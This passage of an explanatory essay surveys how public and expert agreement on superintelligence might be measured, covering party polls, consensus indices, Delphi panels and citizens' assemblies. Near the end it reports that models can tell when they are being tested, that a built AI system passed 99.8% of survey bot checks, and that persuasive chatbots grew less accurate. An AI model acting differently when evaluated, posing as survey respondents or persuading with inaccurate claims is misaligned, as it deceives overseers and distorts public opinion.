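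People can also hold a real opinion without caring much about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of all the voters polled, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked at least two other issues above AI.

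AI may have ranked low because respondents think extinction is far off, doubt that politicians can prevent it, or don't really believe what they told the pollster. Whatever the reason, a politician who opposed the majority view on AI would have risked few votes at the time. Concern rose later in the year, so AI might rank higher in a new poll.

### Support in the least supportive group

Pollsters can check whether a national average hides a large opposed group by reporting the lowest level of support in any party, region or country, much as Remesh does with opinion groups.

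In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The Republican figure is ten points below the national figure and less precise. The poll's overall margin of error is 2.9 points, and if about a third of the respondents were Republicans, their margin would be √3 times as large, or roughly 5 points. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that most Republicans held this view.

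Testing regions is harder because a state with 3% of the population would supply only about 30 people in a national sample of 1,000, which gives a margin of error of 18 points. With so many small groups, at least one will probably have a very low result by chance. Organisers would need a much larger sample and should decide in advance which groups count. They could also preregister their analysis, as the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) did for its 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans.

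The same test can be applied to other questions with results published by party. The table includes figures from Fox News (2026), YouGov (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. The Miami Herald article describes a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns on AI safety. A dash means that the source does not give the figure.

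| Proposition | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy should prioritise protecting the public interest (Fox News, May 2026) | 83% | 82% | 77% | 77% |
| The government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release (Miami Herald) | 76% | — | 64% | 64% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June 2026) | 71% | 59% | 66% | 59% |
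| AI is developing too quickly in the US (Labow, September 2026) | 76% | — | 54% | 54% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Roser, June 2026) | 56% | — | 49% | 49% |
| The US should coordinate with other countries (Fox News, May 2026) | About 60% | 50% | About 40% | About 40% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 53% | 45% | 29% | 29% |

The AI Policy Institute's finding that 64% of Republicans support review before release is better evidence of broad agreement than the 64% in FLI's poll, which is a national average. However, the institute wants such rules, and some of its polls use web panels, which may not represent the public as well as random samples do. Roser cites a poll of a panel that anyone could join, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Only 3% agreed when Pew asked a random sample.

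The two questions about speed suggest that agreement between the parties may be weakening. Republicans were five points behind Democrats in YouGov's poll, but 22 points behind in AP-NORC's poll a few months later. Different methods could explain part of this change. President Trump has also argued against slowing AI because China could gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). His position may also have widened the gap, since supporters often follow their party's leaders when those leaders take opposite positions on an issue.

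### Where agreement breaks down

Broad goals have the most support across parties. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% of all voters surveyed wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

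Republicans and Democrats differ on other priorities. According to Ortutay and Sanders, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to want the government to focus on economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats put more weight on the environment. A law that slowed data centre construction might satisfy one party's priorities at the expense of the other's.

Americans also disagree about whether to slow AI down or stop it. In FLI's poll, 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. The polls were a year apart and used different questions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports a CBS News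 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Many people who accept a pause when it is the only proposal offered probably prefer something milder.

#### When safety has a cost

Questions that mention a drawback give a better idea of how firm support is. In January 2003, for example, Pew found that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

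Quinnipiac's question on safety standards included a trade-off, and 86% of respondents supported the standards "even if it slows down AI development". That is impressive, but most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so to them a slowdown is a benefit.

The firm Public First polled Americans for Politico between September 13 and 15, 2026. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency, gives the results. In the poll, 43% of respondents would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI to make the systems safer, while 37% would accept the risk to keep the American lead. Most respondents (78%) thought there was at least some risk of AI destroying humanity. A pause in developing more advanced systems was favoured by 48%, while 31% wanted development to continue.

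Delaying medical progress could be an even harder trade-off. In FLI's poll, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Pollsters could ask the same people whether they would accept new treatments arriving five years later in return for more safety testing, and check whether strict rules still had support in every party.

#### Who should be in charge

People who want more regulation don't necessarily trust the same institutions to provide it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Respondents in FLI's poll favoured international scientific organisations and national regulators as decision-makers, but those with low knowledge scores ranked the companies that develop AI first. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

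Democrats and Republicans disagree most clearly about international cooperation. In the Fox News poll, voters split 51% to 49% over whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. About six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and about six in ten Republicans preferred independence. This division is a serious obstacle to a prohibition on superintelligence, which no country can make effective alone.

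## Measuring agreement after discussion and among experts

After an assembly or expert panel finishes its discussion, organisers can count how many members chose each answer. They can also measure how far apart the members still are, whether they see the dispute in the same way, and whether each group thinks a shared text reflects its view. Scientific agreement, the first condition of the Statement on Superintelligence, is harder to measure because someone must first decide which scientists to ask.

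### How far apart the answers are

Suppose people rate a proposed rule on superintelligence from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The mean is 3 if everyone picks the midpoint, but it is also 3 if half of them answer 1 and half answer 5, so the mean alone doesn't show how divided people are.

Tastle and Wierman (2005), in *An objective measure of consensus*, proposed an index that distinguishes these groups, so that a facilitator doesn't have to guess how close people are to agreement:

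consensus = 1 + Σ *p* × log₂(1 − |*x* − mean| ÷ range)

Here *x* is a possible answer, *p* is the share of people who chose it, and the range is the distance between the ends of the scale, which is 4 in this case. In the divided group, every answer is 2 points from the mean. Since 1 − 2/4 is 0.5 and log₂(0.5) is −1, the index is 1 − 1 = 0. When everyone picks the midpoint, every distance is 0, log₂(1) is 0, and the index is 1. (Software for the statistical language Stan calculates the reverse, called dissention, which is 1 for the divided group.)

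The index also distinguishes between groups with the same level of support. The last column of the table shows a variant from *Extending the Consensus Measure* (Tastle and Tastle, 2006), which doubles the range and measures each answer's distance from "strongly agree" instead of from the mean.

| Answers | Mean | Index | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half 5 | 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 20% at each point | 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
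| Everyone 3 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 70% answer 5, 30% answer 3 | 4.4 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 70% answer 5, 30% answer 1 | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Everyone 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A rule with 70% support scores 0.65 if the other 30% are neutral but only 0.12 if they are strongly opposed. Counting only the supporters would not show this difference.

However, the original index gives a perfect score to a group in which nobody cares either way. Shared indifference may be enough for choosing the month of an annual safety review, but "strong public buy-in" to superintelligence must mean active support.

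Treating indifference as agreement can produce a decision that nobody wants. Flater (2024) connects this to the Abilene paradox in *Measuring social consensus*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST. In the paradox, a group appears to agree on a plan that none of its members supports. This can happen when a chair asks for objections and takes silence as consent.

The variant lowers an indifferent group's score from 1 to 0.58, but that is close to the 0.50 it gives the bitterly divided group. Organisers would do better to publish the mean and the original index together. When the index is high, a mean near 5 shows strong shared support, and a mean near 3 shows that people are neutral, undecided or lukewarm.

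An index still doesn't determine how much agreement is enough. Flater separates the measurement from the decision rule, and shows that even a simple vote requires a choice about whom to count. If 60 people vote yes, 20 vote no and 20 abstain, support is 75% of those who voted but 60% of those present, so the proposal passes a two-thirds test only if abstentions are excluded. Flater also distinguishes a vote that shows there is no consensus from one with too few voters to show anything. A consultation on AI with low turnout could easily be the second kind.

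### Whether people reason alike

People can give the same answer for unrelated reasons, or disagree while understanding exactly why. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures how well people understand their disagreement, a form of meta-consensus. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) applied it to 19 forums.

Before and after the discussion, participants privately rate about 20 to 40 statements on the issue, known as considerations, and rank a short list of policy options. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings of the considerations and another between their rankings of the options. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Two people who rank four options identically except for swapping their top two have a correlation of 0.8.

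The gap between a pair's two correlations shows how well their reasons match their choices. If they agree about the considerations to the same degree as they agree about the options, the gap is 0. Flechtner writes the index for the whole group as

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap across all pairs)

The table compares two imaginary groups of three people who have discussed superintelligence.

| Pair | Considerations | Options | Gap |
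|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: Ana and Ben | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Group 1: Ana and Carl | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Group 1: Ben and Carl | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Group 2: Dina and Eli | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Group 2: Dina and Fay | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Group 2: Eli and Fay | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

Everyone in Group 1 ranks the options in the same order, but their average gap is 0.8, so their DRI is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. In Group 2, Fay wants nearly the opposite of the others, but the average gap is only 0.1 and the DRI is 0.8. Niemeyer and colleagues stress that the DRI "is not a measure of consensus", and here the group that agrees on the ranking has the much lower DRI.

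The DRI would therefore give a low score to incompletely theorized agreements, such as the one between forecasters who all wanted independent audits of AI systems but expected very different futures. A low score is a sign that the agreement may not last, but it doesn't make the agreement a bad basis for a law.

#### Results from real forums

The DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums. Taking part raised it by about 0.11 on average, on a scale where most groups score between 0 and 1. The score of the jury on the Bloomfield Track, a disputed rainforest road in Australia, rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before the jury met, campaigners' misleading claims had divided jurors who agreed on many of the underlying considerations. In a Swedish study, the score rose in both groups that deliberated but not in the control group, which only filled in the surveys.

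Exercises that built trust at the start, such as having members write their own rules for discussion, made the most difference. Extra days of discussion didn't help. When an issue was complex, forums with a more direct influence on policy tended to score lower, although the difference was significant only between the forums with the most and least direct influence. Members who expect to affect the outcome may start to campaign instead of listening. If the pattern holds more widely, an assembly on superintelligence could also score low, because it would combine a very complex subject with a momentous decision.

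A group's score can also rise because dissenters leave. In one forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics behaved strategically when decision-makers were present, then walked out once they realised that their views would not prevail. The DRI improved after they left. Organisers should therefore report who left and what they thought, because readers could otherwise mistake a walkout for successful deliberation.

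Niemeyer and colleagues argue that social pressure doesn't explain the general rise in the score, since people answer in private and pressure would usually change their choices but not their reasons. They concede that pressure strong enough to change both would raise the score. How much participants differ at the start also matters, so Flechtner measures the average distance between their answers as well. In 1,980 discussions among AI models, that distance tended to grow, whereas human deliberation typically reduces it.

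#### Writing the survey with AI

Each topic needs its own DRI survey, which researchers usually write by interviewing people and studying media coverage. Flechtner's master's thesis, *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025), automates much of this work. Software ranks a large collection of news articles by how closely they match sample statements on each part of the topic. A language model then drafts considerations and policy options from the most relevant articles, and people assess the results. Flechtner built the method for a Swiss citizens' assembly on health costs and checked it against a human-written survey for an earlier assembly on food policy.

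This could make the DRI much cheaper to use, and a model can read far more articles than a research team. But the index covers only what the survey includes. Suppose two people agree on every listed consideration but rank the options differently because one has a religious objection to superintelligence that the survey omits. Their gap will be large even though both are reasoning consistently. News articles are likely to miss objections that journalists rarely cover, so organisers should also ask participants what is missing before finalising the list.

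### Whether each group finds its view in a text

An assembly or an AI mediator may produce a text that gets good ratings on average but leaves one group feeling ignored. OvertonBench is a test of language models' answers, but it also offers a way to check for this problem. Its name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable.

For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 contentious questions. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how fully answers from eight language models represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to sort people into opinion groups, much as Polis does. An answer represents a group if the group's members rate it at least 4 on average, and a model's score is the share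 of groups its answers represent.

On gun control, for example, the researchers found six groups. An answer that represented only the 61% who wanted stricter laws and a mixed group of about 5% would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting the groups by size would give the same answer a score of about 0.66. The unweighted score is better for finding neglected minorities, but the weighted score drops less when an answer omits views that almost nobody holds.

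The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 across all the questions. Counting a group as represented if any of the eight models represented it would have raised the score to only 0.69. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Models with higher scores tended to be those that people in an earlier study had judged more politically slanted. A text can seem neutral because it takes a bland middle position that few groups would recognise as their own.

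A group's average rating can be high even when some members are unhappy. If eight of ten people rate an answer 5 and two rate it 1, the average is 4.2 and the whole group counts as represented.

A text can represent every camp without resolving any of their disagreements, as can the short lists that generative social choice produces. To test an agreed text on superintelligence, organisers would need to ask each group whether the text includes its view and whether the group can accept the text.

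Small changes to the question matter when measuring representation. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a change to the instructions for an AI judge that predicts people's ratings. The judge was first asked whether an answer represents one particular user, and then whether it includes that user's perspective among several. The paper acknowledges that this changes the definition of representation. The second question is easier to satisfy, since one sentence about a minority's view might be enough.

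A text could also score well by listing every imaginable view. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures both coverage, the share of people's real views that a text includes, and validity, the share of the text's views that people really hold. If a text includes all six real views on gun control and six that nobody holds, coverage is 100% but validity is 50%. Both figures depend on who supplied the list of real views and who judged which were defensible.

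### Looking for consensus among experts

The Statement on Superintelligence requires "broad scientific consensus" but doesn't specify how to establish it. One established tool is the Delphi method, which researchers first used to forecast technology. Organisers send a panel of experts an anonymous questionnaire, summarise the answers and the reasons behind them, and send the summary back with another round of questions. Experts can then revise their answers without backing down in public, and they are less influenced by who is famous than they would be in a meeting.

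The Delphi method doesn't determine how much agreement counts as consensus. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, call the usual thresholds of 70% to 80% arbitrary. Their scheme requires at least 75% agreement and shared reasons for "strong" consensus, and 67% to 74% agreement with only minor reservations for "operational" consensus. Checking the reasons is an improvement, but these percentages are just as arbitrary.

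Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, report a Delphi study on European AI governance that they ran in 2024. Using thresholds from an earlier study, they counted anything above 80% as high consensus, above 70% as medium and above 60% as low. The first round had 22 respondents, so one person's answer could change the label.

| Experts who agree, out of 22 | Share | Ojanen and colleagues | Speed and Metwally, if the reasons fit |
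|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 82% | High | Strong |
| 17 | 77% | Medium | Strong |
| 16 | 73% | Medium | Operational |
| 15 | 68% | Low | Operational |

The European panel's membership also changed between rounds. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts and received 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second. Of the 29 people who took part, only 12 answered both rounds. The second questionnaire asked different questions and described the earlier results only in general terms, so the study couldn't show whether experts converged.

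Ojanen and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi, a variant that maps disagreements instead of resolving them, and let new experts join to get more perspectives. They still found agreement that the future of European AI rules depends more on enforcement than on technical details. The experts also considered greater citizen participation desirable but less likely to happen, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build public consensus in Europe.

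In a conventional Delphi, a panel that loses members can seem to converge even though nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 20 of 30 experts agree that a safety method works, which is 67%. If five of the ten dissenters leave, support among the remaining 25 rises to 80%. Speed and Metwally mention studies that lost far more, over 90% of their participants. A fair report would give the final result for everyone who started, counting the last known answer of anyone who left.

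### What experts report about AI safety

Surveys reach far more researchers than a Delphi panel does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5%. A different random subset was asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from humans' inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so some of these answers must have depended on the wording.

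Respondents also disagreed more widely than the medians suggest. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. They were far from broadly agreeing that developers will build superintelligence safely, although the survey is now three years old and AI has advanced a great deal since.

Even if every scientist put the risk at 5%, they could still disagree about whether that was safe enough. Agreement on the size of the risk therefore wouldn't meet the statement's scientific condition, part of which is a question for the public.

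The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises research instead of polling experts. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) nominated members of its advisory panel. On loss of control, it concludes that there is "still insufficient evidence" to determine whether and how the risk will arise from today's AI capabilities and tendencies. It also notes growing evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them, which makes a good test result less reassuring. Experts would struggle even to agree on the level of capability at which safeguards should become mandatory.

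The report's first edition, in January 2025, described the disagreement more directly. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Experts with any of these views can endorse a statement that the evidence is insufficient. Such a statement is useful because it shows that the consensus the Statement on Superintelligence calls for doesn't yet exist. But readers can't tell from a jointly written report how many contributors held each view, or how reluctantly some accepted the final wording.

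Experts find it easier to agree on what to study. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) came out of a May 2026 meeting held to increase investment in AI safety research. It lists researchers from Chinese universities, Huawei and Japan's AI safety institute, a notable range given the rivalry between governments. But not knowing whether AI can be made safe is itself a reason people can agree on research priorities.

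### Who counts as an expert

Any claim of scientific consensus depends on the choice of experts. Suppose organisers ask whether developers can build superintelligence safely, and get these invented results:

- 170 of 200 machine learning researchers agree (85%).
- 15 of 50 AI safety specialists agree (30%).
- 20 of 50 governance scholars agree (40%).

The same expert opinions can show different levels of consensus depending on how they are counted. If only the machine learning researchers count, support is 85%, which is high consensus by the European study's thresholds. If all 300 experts count equally, support is 68%, which is low consensus. If each field has equal weight, support is about 52%, which isn't consensus.

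*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did not close the gap. The specialists knew more about AI, but people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to specialise in its risks. The superforecasters had better records, but mostly on questions that were settled within a few years.

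The first round of the European Delphi included eight academics in AI governance, law and ethics, seven people from think tanks and other nonprofits, five EU policymakers and only two people from industry. Just 18% expected AI's risks to society to be extreme within two decades, and several were more worried about nearer-term harms than about human extinction. A panel of engineers who test frontier models might have had quite different worries.

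Seniority can matter too. For a study of athletic training, Speed and Metwally chose six senior practitioners and kept them separate from eight less experienced people who would typically have qualified for a standard Delphi. They also put the questions to Google's Gemini model, which had reproduced 95% of the conclusions of published expert panels in an earlier test. That makes AI a promising assistant for such panels, but a model shouldn't count as one of the experts when the question is whether AI is safe.

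Which experts to ask also depends on the wording of the condition. The Pro-Human AI Declaration's condition is that superintelligence "can" be built safely, which is mostly a technical question. The 2025 statement's wording is "will", so the answer also depends on how companies and governments behave. Economists, lawyers and people who have investigated industrial accidents know more about that than most computer scientists do.

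Employees of AI companies are the hardest group to fit into an expert panel. They may be the only people who have worked with the most capable unreleased models, but many of them would profit from a finding that development is safe. Excluding them would lose important evidence, and letting them dominate the panel would make its conclusion hard to trust. Organisers could include them, publish each group's results separately, and require agreement within every group, including the independent safety specialists. The organisers would have to set the groups and the threshold for agreement before anyone answered.

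## Whether the agreement of a small group holds for a whole society

Members of a mini-public hear evidence and discuss it for days, while the rest of the public does not. The members' agreement may therefore not extend to everyone else. British Columbia and Ireland each put an assembly's conclusions to a public vote, with very different results.

### British Columbia's two votes

In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia asked an assembly of 160 residents, chosen by lottery, whether to change its voting system. Under that system, the New Democratic Party (NDP) had stayed in power in 1996 with fewer votes than the Liberals, and the Liberals had won 77 of 79 seats in 2001 with 57% of the vote. The assembly voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote (STV), in which people rank candidates and each district elects several of them.

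For the result of the May 2005 referendum to bind the government, STV needed 60% of the vote and a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. It won a majority in 77 districts but failed with 57.69% of the vote, according to Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005). Support fell to 39.1% in a second referendum in 2009, according to the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *2005, 2009, 2018 electoral referenda*.

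Chance can't explain the gap between 95% support for STV in the assembly and 58% in the province. If the 153 members who voted had been a random sample of the 2005 electorate, about 88 of them would have backed it, give or take 12. Most of the gap probably came from what members learned, though people who volunteer for a year of work on voting systems may also be keener on reform than other voters.

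Most voters knew little about STV. The political scientist Ken Carty, who had worked with the assembly, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that most people who voted yes knew about the assembly and approved of it, while most who knew nothing voted no. In the testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he described the yes vote as a signal of approval for an initiative by fellow citizens. The majority in 2005 was therefore partly due to trust in the assembly.

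Carty, Cutler and Fournier (2009), in *Who Killed BC-STV?*, compared surveys from both referendums and found that this trust had not lasted and that the assembly's influence had "all but evaporated" by the second. Support among Liberal voters fell by 30 points to about one in five, while support among NDP and Green voters fell by less than five points. The Liberals were in government, and their voters had become more comfortable with a system that gives one party a majority. Voters had learned little about STV in the meantime, correctly answering an average of 2.5 out of 6 factual questions.

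The ballot wording had also changed. In 2005 voters decided whether to adopt the system "as recommended by the Citizens' Assembly", and in 2009 they chose between the existing system and one the assembly had "proposed". Carty and colleagues suspect that this change reduced the vote for STV but could not measure by how much.

Pilon (2010), in *The 2005 and 2009 Referenda on Voting System Change in British Columbia*, puts more of the blame on politicians. The government spent $5.5 million on the assembly but only $800,000 on publicity for the first referendum, and it set the 60% threshold without compelling precedent. Pilon also argues that many voters ignored their party leaders' muted opposition in 2005 because the party system was in flux, then followed their leaders again once the usual contest between left and right returned. The two accounts differ on the assembly's importance, but in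 both, few voters reached a decision the way its members had.

### Ireland's closer match

The 99 randomly chosen members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly discussed abortion over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. The constitution had in effect banned abortion since 1983. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban and let parliament legislate.

The 66% vote in the referendum and the 64% of assembly members who supported abortion without restriction were responses to different questions. Commentators still often present the assembly as an accurate forecast, and I-CONnect's *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* compares the two figures and calls the match "a striking correlation". The table compares responses to more similar questions, using the ballots that the Citizens' Assembly (2017) published, the referendum result and an exit poll by the national broadcaster,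 RTÉ.

| Question | Assembly | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Should the constitutional ban change? | 87% yes (79 votes to 12) | 66.4% yes (referendum) |
| Should abortion be available without restriction, at least up to 12 weeks? | 64% yes | 52% yes (exit poll) |

On these questions the assembly was 12 to 20 points more liberal than the public. The two were still much closer than in British Columbia, and the majority in both took the same side each time.

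Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion and the referendum that followed seem to have agreed mainly because most people had already made up their minds. Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2020), in *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide*, found that members largely favoured liberalisation from the start, and that 62% of the public supported repeal while the assembly was still meeting. In the exit poll, 75% of voters said they had always known how they would vote, and only 1% said they had decided after the assembly. Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *The death of conservative Ireland?*, found that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote for change, but these voters may also have differed from others in other ways.

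Recruitment may have widened the gap. Recruiters told potential members that abortion was on the agenda and excluded anyone who campaigned on it. Farrell and colleagues suggest that some conservatives may have stayed away because they felt at odds with public opinion.

The assembly had more effect on politicians than on voters. A parliamentary committee followed its lead in recommending a referendum and outlining the legislation, which went much further than observers had expected. The referendum produced a clear majority but probably not a consensus. Although every region voted yes, 59% of people aged 65 and over voted no. Between the 2016 and 2018 exit polls, the share of voters in the middle on abortion shrank from 30% to 25%, while the shares at both ends grew.

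Ireland's next attempt, which followed a different assembly, on gender equality, failed. In March 2024 the government held two referendums, on the definition of the family and on care. Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality* reports that 67.7% and 73.9% voted no. These votes don't show that the public rejected the assembly's own proposals, because the government had changed the wording. In CIVICUS's interview *The referendums failed because the government overlooked the need to engage*, a campaigner also blames the short time for public debate.

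A vote on AI could resemble either case. Many people already have a view on whether companies should build superintelligence, as the Irish did on abortion. But few have a view on which safety tests a licence should require, so support for an assembly's detailed plan would probably depend on whether voters trusted the assembly, as it did with STV.

### Whether outsiders accept the verdict

People who like a decision rarely object to how it was made, so the best test of an assembly's legitimacy is how people who disagree with the decision react. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, tested this with 1,309 people in Ireland. They asked whether participants supported a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, then described an imaginary decision that always went against the participant's preference. Some participants read that parliament had made the decision, and others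 read that it was made by referendum. The descriptions also varied in whether a citizens' assembly had met first and what it had recommended.

| Change in the process | Effect on perceived fairness (0–10) | Effect on acceptance (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly met and the decision followed its advice | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| An assembly met and the decision went against its advice | +0.5 | +0.1 (not significant) |
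| A referendum decided instead of parliament | +1.5 | +1.2 |

An assembly helped people on the losing side accept the decision only if its advice was followed, and a referendum helped about twice as much. Most of the assembly's effect came from people who distrusted politicians. Overruling an assembly did not make the losing side angrier than not holding one. But the decision was fictional, and people might react more strongly to a real one that raised their taxes.

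Evidence from a real assembly is less encouraging. In 2022, an assembly of 100 people in Luxembourg proposed 56 climate measures. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues asked 1,777 residents how acceptable they would find carrying out five of the stricter ones, including lower speed limits and a tax on fossil fuels (*When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, 2025). The average answer was 4.0 out of 10. Residents' agreement with the proposals explained most of the variation in their answers, and each additional point of agreement was associated with a 0.88-point increase in acceptance.

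Opponents of the measures were more willing to accept them if they thought well of citizens' assemblies. Paulis and colleagues see this as a way to win the losers' consent. But the study can't show that better procedures would make opponents more accepting, because people who are generally more willing to compromise might rate both the assemblies and the measures more highly.

Strong feelings make acceptance less likely. *Perception of the legitimacy of citizens' assemblies in deeply divided places*, a study of Northern Ireland, found that the public generally supported an assembly's decisions, even ones they disagreed with, but that people with strong ideological views were less supportive. In a survey of 15 Western European countries, Pilet and colleagues (2023) found that support for assemblies depended partly on whether people expected a result they would like. Someone who thinks superintelligence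 could kill everyone, or that a ban would cost millions of lives, is unlikely to change their mind because 100 strangers did.

### Whether changed views last

Agreement reached in a weekend is less useful if participants return to their old opinions. The best-known follow-up study is of America in One Room, a 2019 event at which more than 500 registered voters from across the United States discussed five major issues. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that about a year later, participants still differed significantly from a control group in whom they intended to vote for and how they voted.

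The researchers attribute this to a lasting increase in political engagement. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that participants kept their opinions. A participant could follow the news more closely for a year and, as a result, drop the position they had reached at the event. To find out whether a consensus on AI had lasted, researchers would have to ask participants the original policy questions again.

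Even if participants keep their new views, they will still differ from everyone else. In *Scaling dialogue for democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues use another event with a one-year follow-up to ask whether technology could spread deliberation to the wider public. Spreading deliberation this way would address the difference only if people who would never volunteer for such an event took part.

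### Which public should count

Fishkin argues that a mini-public shows what the electorate would think if everyone could deliberate. On this view, people's considered judgement is a better guide to policy than their first answer to a pollster. In British Columbia, following informed opinion would have meant adopting the single transferable vote.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that a mini-public can't both mirror the public and improve on its opinions. A random draw makes members resemble everyone else, but deliberation then changes their views, so they no longer represent what other people think. Citizens who are told to follow the assembly must defer to it blindly, because they haven't worked through the reasoning themselves. They also can't assume that they would have ended up in the majority. In Ireland, for example, 36% of members still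 did not support abortion without restriction after five weekends.

Fishkin has the stronger case when the aim is to find out which policy people would choose if they understood the issue, but Lafont does when the aim is consent. The Statement on Superintelligence requires "strong public buy-in", which hypothetical agreement doesn't provide, so an assembly could unanimously endorse a safety plan without meeting that condition.

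Lafont would keep mini-publics to challenge a settled majority or give everyone else arguments to consider, as long as they don't decide on other people's behalf. A survey experiment by researchers in Finland supports this use. Showing people a mini-public's recommendations and arguments raised their trust in it, but telling them who had organised it and how competent it was did not.

### Evidence that AI can distort

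An assembly's report has to compete with campaigns, which can now use AI to argue with each voter individually. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

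In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for election candidates. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points. Participants had agreed to the conversation, whereas many voters would ignore a campaign's chatbot, so the effect on an election would probably be smaller. However, the models have improved since the study.

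A chatbot that gives accurate arguments on both sides could leave people better informed, so persuasion by AI isn't always a distortion. But poll results don't show whether people heard both sides or only one. AI companies also have a stake in AI policy, and people may well ask those companies' chatbots about it.

#### Participants who don't exist

Fake public participation is older than language models. When the US telecommunications regulator consulted the public on internet rules in 2017, it received over 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. AI makes convincing fakes much cheaper to produce. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that large groups of AI-run accounts could create the appearance of a consensus that doesn't exist. Their warning is not an estimate of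 how often this happens.

Online surveys are also vulnerable to fake respondents. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI system that answers them as a consistent, made-up person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), he reports that the system passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake answers could have changed the leader in seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

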